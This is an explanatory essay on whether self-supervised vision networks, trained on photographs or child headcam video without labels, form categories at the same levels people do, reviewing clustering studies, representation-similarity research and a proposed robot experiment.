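A model trained on captions may call a terrier "a dog" only because people do. A network trained only on pictures can't have copied the word, so if it still groups dogs together, the cause must be the pictures, the network's design or how its designers trained it.

### Learning from pictures alone

In self-supervised learning, a network learns to predict or match parts of its data, and nobody tells it what the data show. A common method, contrastive learning, starts by making two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it in different places and changing the colours. The network turns each copy into a list of numbers, its representation of the picture. Training makes the representations of the two copies more alike and pushes them away from those of other photographs. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025),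 in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, give the quantity that one such program, SimCLR, tries to reduce. For a single copy it is

loss = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ) ]

Here s₊ is the copy's similarity to its partner, the sum runs over all the pictures it might match, and τ sets how sharply the formula separates good matches from bad ones. Suppose τ is 0.5, the partner has a similarity of 0.8, and copies of two other photographs have 0.2 each. The loss is then 0.47. If training lowers the other two similarities to zero, the loss falls to 0.34.

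Other methods learn without comparing different photographs. DINO gives two networks differently altered copies of the same photograph and trains one to predict the other's representation. Masked image modelling hides much of a picture and trains a network to fill in the missing parts.

None of these procedures labels two terriers as belonging together. Contrastive learning even pushes their photographs apart, treating each as its own category. Dogs probably end up close together anyway because the network describes all pictures with a limited set of features, and two terriers share more of these than a terrier and a teapot do.

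Researchers often test what such a network has learned by training a simple classifier on its representations, using labelled pictures. If the classifier can separate dogs from cats, the network has learned the difference, but the researchers supplied the two categories. Clustering is a better test of what the network does unaided. A program groups the pictures by their representations alone, and the researchers then compare the groups with human labels. But many clustering programs, like the one in Shani's study of language models, must be given the number of groups in advance.

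### Which level comes out most cleanly

Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, came closest to comparing levels. They used networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, to cluster pictures the networks had never seen. One set had 100,000 photographs of 10,000 species, labelled at seven ranks from kingdom to species. The clusters agreed well with the labels for kingdom, phylum and class (the rank of birds and mammals), but agreement fell steeply at narrower ranks, to at most 10% for species. In a test on insects, agreement was highest for order (the rank of beetles), which was the broadest rank tested.

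The score is biased towards broad categories, which may be why these results seem to support the view that minds start with them. It measures how much of the uncertainty about a label is removed by knowing the cluster. Suppose a network sorts the eight things in the shed perfectly into chairs, lamps, hammers and saws. Knowing the cluster then provides the 1 bit needed to tell furniture from tools and the 2 bits needed to tell the four middle categories apart, but only 2 of the 3 bits needed to identify the individual thing. Before any correction for chance, the network scores 100% at the broad level, 100% at the middle level and 67% for individual things, even though it grouped them at the middle level.

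A newer network did far better with species. In *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026), clusters from DINOv3 scored 0.961 for birds and 0.954 for mammals, where 1 is a perfect match with the labels. The older DINOv2 scored 0.903 and 0.855. The score also falls when a species is split across several groups. The test involved a few dozen species rather than 10,000, and DINOv3 had trained on far more pictures than Lowe's networks, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But the level at which a network groups images most cleanly evidently depends on the network and the test. "Sparrow" was below the basic level for the Berkeley students, yet a network that never learned the word can form clean groups about as broad as that category.

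Muttenthaler and colleagues collected people's odd-one-out choices for sets of three pictures, which allow another comparison with networks. When two pictures came from one class and the third from another, DINO and DINOv2 agreed with people about 90% of the time, close to people's agreement with each other. People typically answered these trios in 2 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for other kinds. The two networks agreed with people only 52% and 57% of the time on three broadly different things, and 63% and 58% of the time on three things from one category. So a network can find clear boundaries between classes without labels. However, many ImageNet classes are as narrow as a single breed of dog, so these boundaries aren't necessarily at the basic level.

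Takahashi and colleagues compared people's judgments of 1,854 objects with neural networks' representations of them. Using only the distances between objects, they tried to match each object in the human data with the same object in a network's representation. For self-supervised networks, they got no more matches right than chance, but for CLIP, which learns from pictures with captions, they got about 20% right. The self-supervised networks did beat chance when a match only had to be in the right broad category, such as animal, tool or furniture, and their clusters partly followed these categories. This is good evidence that a network can find something like superordinate categories without names, but it is little help with basic-level ones, because the test had one picture of each object, and a single picture of a dog can't show whether the network groups dogs together.

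A network's groups can also cut across the taxonomy. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026) reports that when regions within pictures were clustered using the smaller of two versions of DINOv2, the clusters followed kinds of animal, such as cats, bears, elephants and horses. With the larger version, they followed body parts, so that the faces of several species shared a cluster. This is a loose observation based on looking at examples, but it suggests that making a network bigger can change what it groups together. Tversky and Hemenway thought that shared parts hold basic-level categories together for people, whereas the larger network seems to group the parts themselves.

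A network may also encode several levels at once. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a representation down into a few active features, and found ImageNet's hierarchy implicitly encoded in the vision model DINOv2. As with the language model that connected dogs with animals, this doesn't show that the network favours any one level.

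None of these studies compares superordinate, basic and subordinate categories of the same objects on equal terms, so they don't show which of the three a network finds most easily without labels.

### Learning from a child's view

Photographs from the internet are very different from what a child sees, so some researchers train networks on video from cameras that children wear on their heads. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) used 194 hours of video from one child, recorded when the child was between 6 and 30 months old. If the child was awake for 12 hours a day, that is about 2% of what the child saw in that period.

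In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained networks without labels on about 200 hours of such video. Their best networks performed on average about 70% as well as a strong network trained on ImageNet, and they learned broad semantic categories. This makes it more believable that a child could learn some categories before learning their names, but it doesn't show which level, if any, is favoured. Takahashi and colleagues describe a related experiment in which a CLIP model learned to match words with objects from one child's video and could recognise new examples. That model also received what adults said to the child, so it had human names.

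Infants also see the same individual objects many times. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) examined infants' views of eight kinds of object, recorded by a camera on the child's forehead, and attributes their ability to generalise from few examples to this repetition. An infant might have a thousand views of one cup, whereas an internet collection might have one picture each of a thousand cups. A learner with the infant's data has good reason to start with a category for that particular cup, which is narrower than any level in the 1976 experiments.

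Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, compared 24 children aged five to seven with an 18-layer image network. Both learned invented categories, such as "modis", from six pairs of pictures. The defining feature was size, shape or surface pattern. In the easy pairs, the objects lined up so that this feature stood out. In the hard pairs, other features obscured it. The table gives the scores when only one of the six pairs had a label.

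| Defining feature | Children, easy pairs | Network, easy pairs | Children, hard pairs | Network, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 69% | 91% | 56% | 100% |
| Shape | 100% | 53% | 79% | 60% |
| Pattern | 100% | 68% | 81% | 72% |

Shape was easy for the children but the hardest feature for the network. Labelling all six pairs raised the network's score for shape to 80% with the easy pairs but left it at 60% with the hard ones.

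The network and the children did not learn under equal conditions. The network apparently had no earlier training, while the children had years of experience with objects and their names. For unlabelled pairs, the network received a signal indicating whether the two objects were of the same kind, but the children heard only "Look at these!" The categories were also all about equally broad, so the result is evidence about which boundaries are easy to learn, but not about which level is preferred.

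### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that different kinds of networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of perfect forms behind the things we see. Their evidence included growing similarity between the representations of models trained on pictures and those of models trained on text.

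Researchers compare two networks the way they compare monkey and human brains, by looking at how each relates the same items to one another rather than at the individual numbers. One measure takes each item's ten nearest neighbours in both networks and counts how many match. If four of the ten match, the item scores 0.4. With 1,024 items, two unrelated networks should score about 0.01 (10/1,023). Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once.

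Maria Brbić's team at the Swiss university EPFL began with a simple question about why two random, untrained networks should get any similarity score above zero (EPFL, *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, 2026). *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives two reasons why bigger networks look more alike than they are.

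Width and depth can both raise two networks' CKA score, a measure of how similarly they represent the same items, even when the networks are unrelated. Width is the number of values a network uses to represent each item. For random values, the expected score is roughly d/(n + d), where d is the width and n is the number of items. With 1,024 items, two random networks of width 1,024 would score about 0.5, and two of width 8,192 about 0.89. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. A network with 12 layers and one with 32 have 384 pairs of layers, so the best score will be high partly by luck.

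Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the items, so that each picture went with the wrong caption, and repeating the whole calculation many times, including the choice of the best layers. They set a threshold that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, counted only the part of the real score above it, and rescaled that part so that perfect agreement was still 1. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

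They then repeated the 2024 comparison, with 1,024 pictures and captions and 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models.

| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities between all pairs of items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The whole arrangement of items | 0.89 | 0.39 |
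| Nearest neighbours | Which ten items are closest | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The models still agreed increasingly on which items were close to each other, but not on how close they were. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the original hypothesis. They also found this agreement about neighbours in models of video and text.

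In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, they linked all the items into a tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted how many links each pair of models shared. All 204 pairs shared more links than chance would predict, and larger models generally shared more. This is a weaker test of large-scale agreement than it seems, because such a tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links.

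The results on distance are more informative. You and colleagues gave a shared link less credit the more two models disagreed about its relative length. When a 10% disagreement cut the credit to 39%, the average scores fell to between 35% and 39% of their original values. With a stricter rule, they fell to about 6%. Making the rule stricter will always lower the scores, but here it also weakened the tendency of larger models to agree more, which didn't have to happen.

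### The same neighbours at different levels

A preferred level depends on the distances that these models don't share. Suppose two networks join the things in the shed with the same seven links. Four links join things of the same middle category, such as two chairs. Two more join chairs with lamps and hammers with saws, and the last joins furniture with tools. In one network, these three kinds of link have lengths of 1, 5 and 6. The largest jump is from 1 to 5, so a program that cuts the tree there gets chairs, lamps, hammers and saws. In the other network, the lengths are 1, 2 and 6, so the largest jump is from 2 to 6 and the same program gets furniture and tools. The preferred levels differ even though the two networks have identical trees and can have identical lists of neighbours.

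*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that networks trained to sort pictures into as few as eight broad classes matched the brain responses of people and macaques as well as, or better than, networks trained on many narrow classes. These networks learned from labels, so we know how broad the categories were that each was trained to output. If both kinds of network match a brain about equally well, we can't use the match to work out which level the brain favours.

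### Texture and altered pictures

Networks can also agree with people on ordinary photographs while relying on different features. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people chose one of the two, they went by shape about 96% of the time, compared with about 22% for a standard image classifier. Such a classifier might have categories as broad as "cat" and "elephant" but put the altered cat with the elephants. It would also benefit little from the shared outlines that Rosch and colleagues thought made basic-level categories easy.

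This bias depends on the network and its training. Dehghani and colleagues reported in 2023 that a vision model with 22 billion parameters classified by shape in 87% of such conflicts. Lowe and colleagues cite a study of artificial scenes in which clusters from self-supervised networks mostly followed shape rather than colour or texture. The small network in Qiu and Leong's experiment, however, still did worst on shape. Texture bias is therefore no longer a good argument that artificial networks in general must see things differently, though any particular network may still have it.

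A more persistent difference between networks and people involves adversarial images, which are pictures with small changes that people barely notice, chosen to fool a network. In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a remedy. Their network processed each picture at several resolutions at once and combined the outputs of several of its layers. When they searched for changes that would fool it, the changes often looked to people like the thing the network mistook the picture for. This suggests that some of the disagreement comes from how networks sample a picture, and that sampling it more like the eye does could reduce it. But a team led by Jie Zhang soon found attacks that overcame most of the network's resistance, so the changes that fool it don't always have to be meaningful to people.

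### The people behind the pictures

A collection of photographs still reflects the choices of the people who made it after the labels are removed. ImageNet's compilers searched the internet for pictures using a list of nouns and had people check the results. A network that trains on ImageNet without labels never sees the word "terrier", but it sees hundreds of terriers because somebody searched for the word. DINOv2 trained on a much larger collection, but Lowe and colleagues left it out of their study because that collection overlaps in subject matter with all the usual test sets.

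Photographers have an even more direct influence. Someone photographing a chair has already decided that it is one thing, and usually stands far enough back to get all of it in the frame, near the middle. Contrastive learning depends heavily on these choices. Two random crops of a photograph of a dog will probably both show some of the dog, so matching them teaches the network that a dog's head goes with its legs, whereas two crops from a camera drifting through a room might show a chair leg and a patch of carpet. When designers also choose to change the colours of the crops, the network learns to treat a red cup and a blue one as much the same.

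Backgrounds also affect how networks group pictures. In 2020, Xiao and colleagues cut objects out of photographs and put them on other backgrounds, and Lowe and colleagues later clustered these altered pictures. One self-supervised network's clusters scored 59% with backgrounds from the same class and 43% with random backgrounds. The score of a similar network that had learned from labels fell less, from 71% to 60%. A self-supervised network's categories may therefore depend partly on where people tend to photograph things.

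Video from a camera worn on a child's head reduces the photographer's influence, but people still shape what it shows. The camera moves with a human head at a human height, in a home that adults have filled with cups and chairs.

### Data without a photographer

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka et al., 2025) compared nearly 60 scientific models. Some took in chemical formulas written as text and others the positions of atoms, yet they represented molecules in strongly similar ways. The data weren't photographs, so models can agree without data shaped by human eyesight or a human sense of what makes a good picture. But chemists still chose which molecules to include and which properties to predict.

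Molecules also have a taxonomy, in which ethanol is an alcohol and alcohols are organic compounds. Researchers could test whether a model groups molecules most readily at the level of "alcohol". This would help show whether a network without human senses has a basic level at all. It would be less useful for deciding whether that level matches the one people use, since most people have never sorted molecules.

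A more decisive experiment would use familiar objects and vary the sensor and the task separately. Suppose a small flying robot carries either a sonar sensor like a bat's or an ordinary camera. Its task is to find either places where it can perch or surfaces that could support a seated person, and a mechanical test checks its answers. The researchers would train a new network for each of the four combinations, with no words and no previously trained parts. The robot's program would control where it flies and when it records. It would make some flights in houses and others in woods, where nobody made the objects to fit human categories.

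Each network would have to store what it encountered as a limited set of categories, with a penalty for every extra one. The researchers would vary the penalty over a range they had fixed beforehand based on the robot's memory. The network would have a favoured level if the same groups persisted over much of that range, but not if the groups grew steadily broader as the penalty rose. The researchers would wait until after this check to compare the groups with human categories at all three levels, using a score that penalised groups that were too broad or too narrow.

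If all four networks settled on groups like "chair" and "tree", the structure of the world would be the best explanation. If the groups changed with only the sensor or only the task, the researchers would know which mattered more. A robot that used sonar to look for perches might group the back of a chair with branches and fence rails, and have no category that included the seat.
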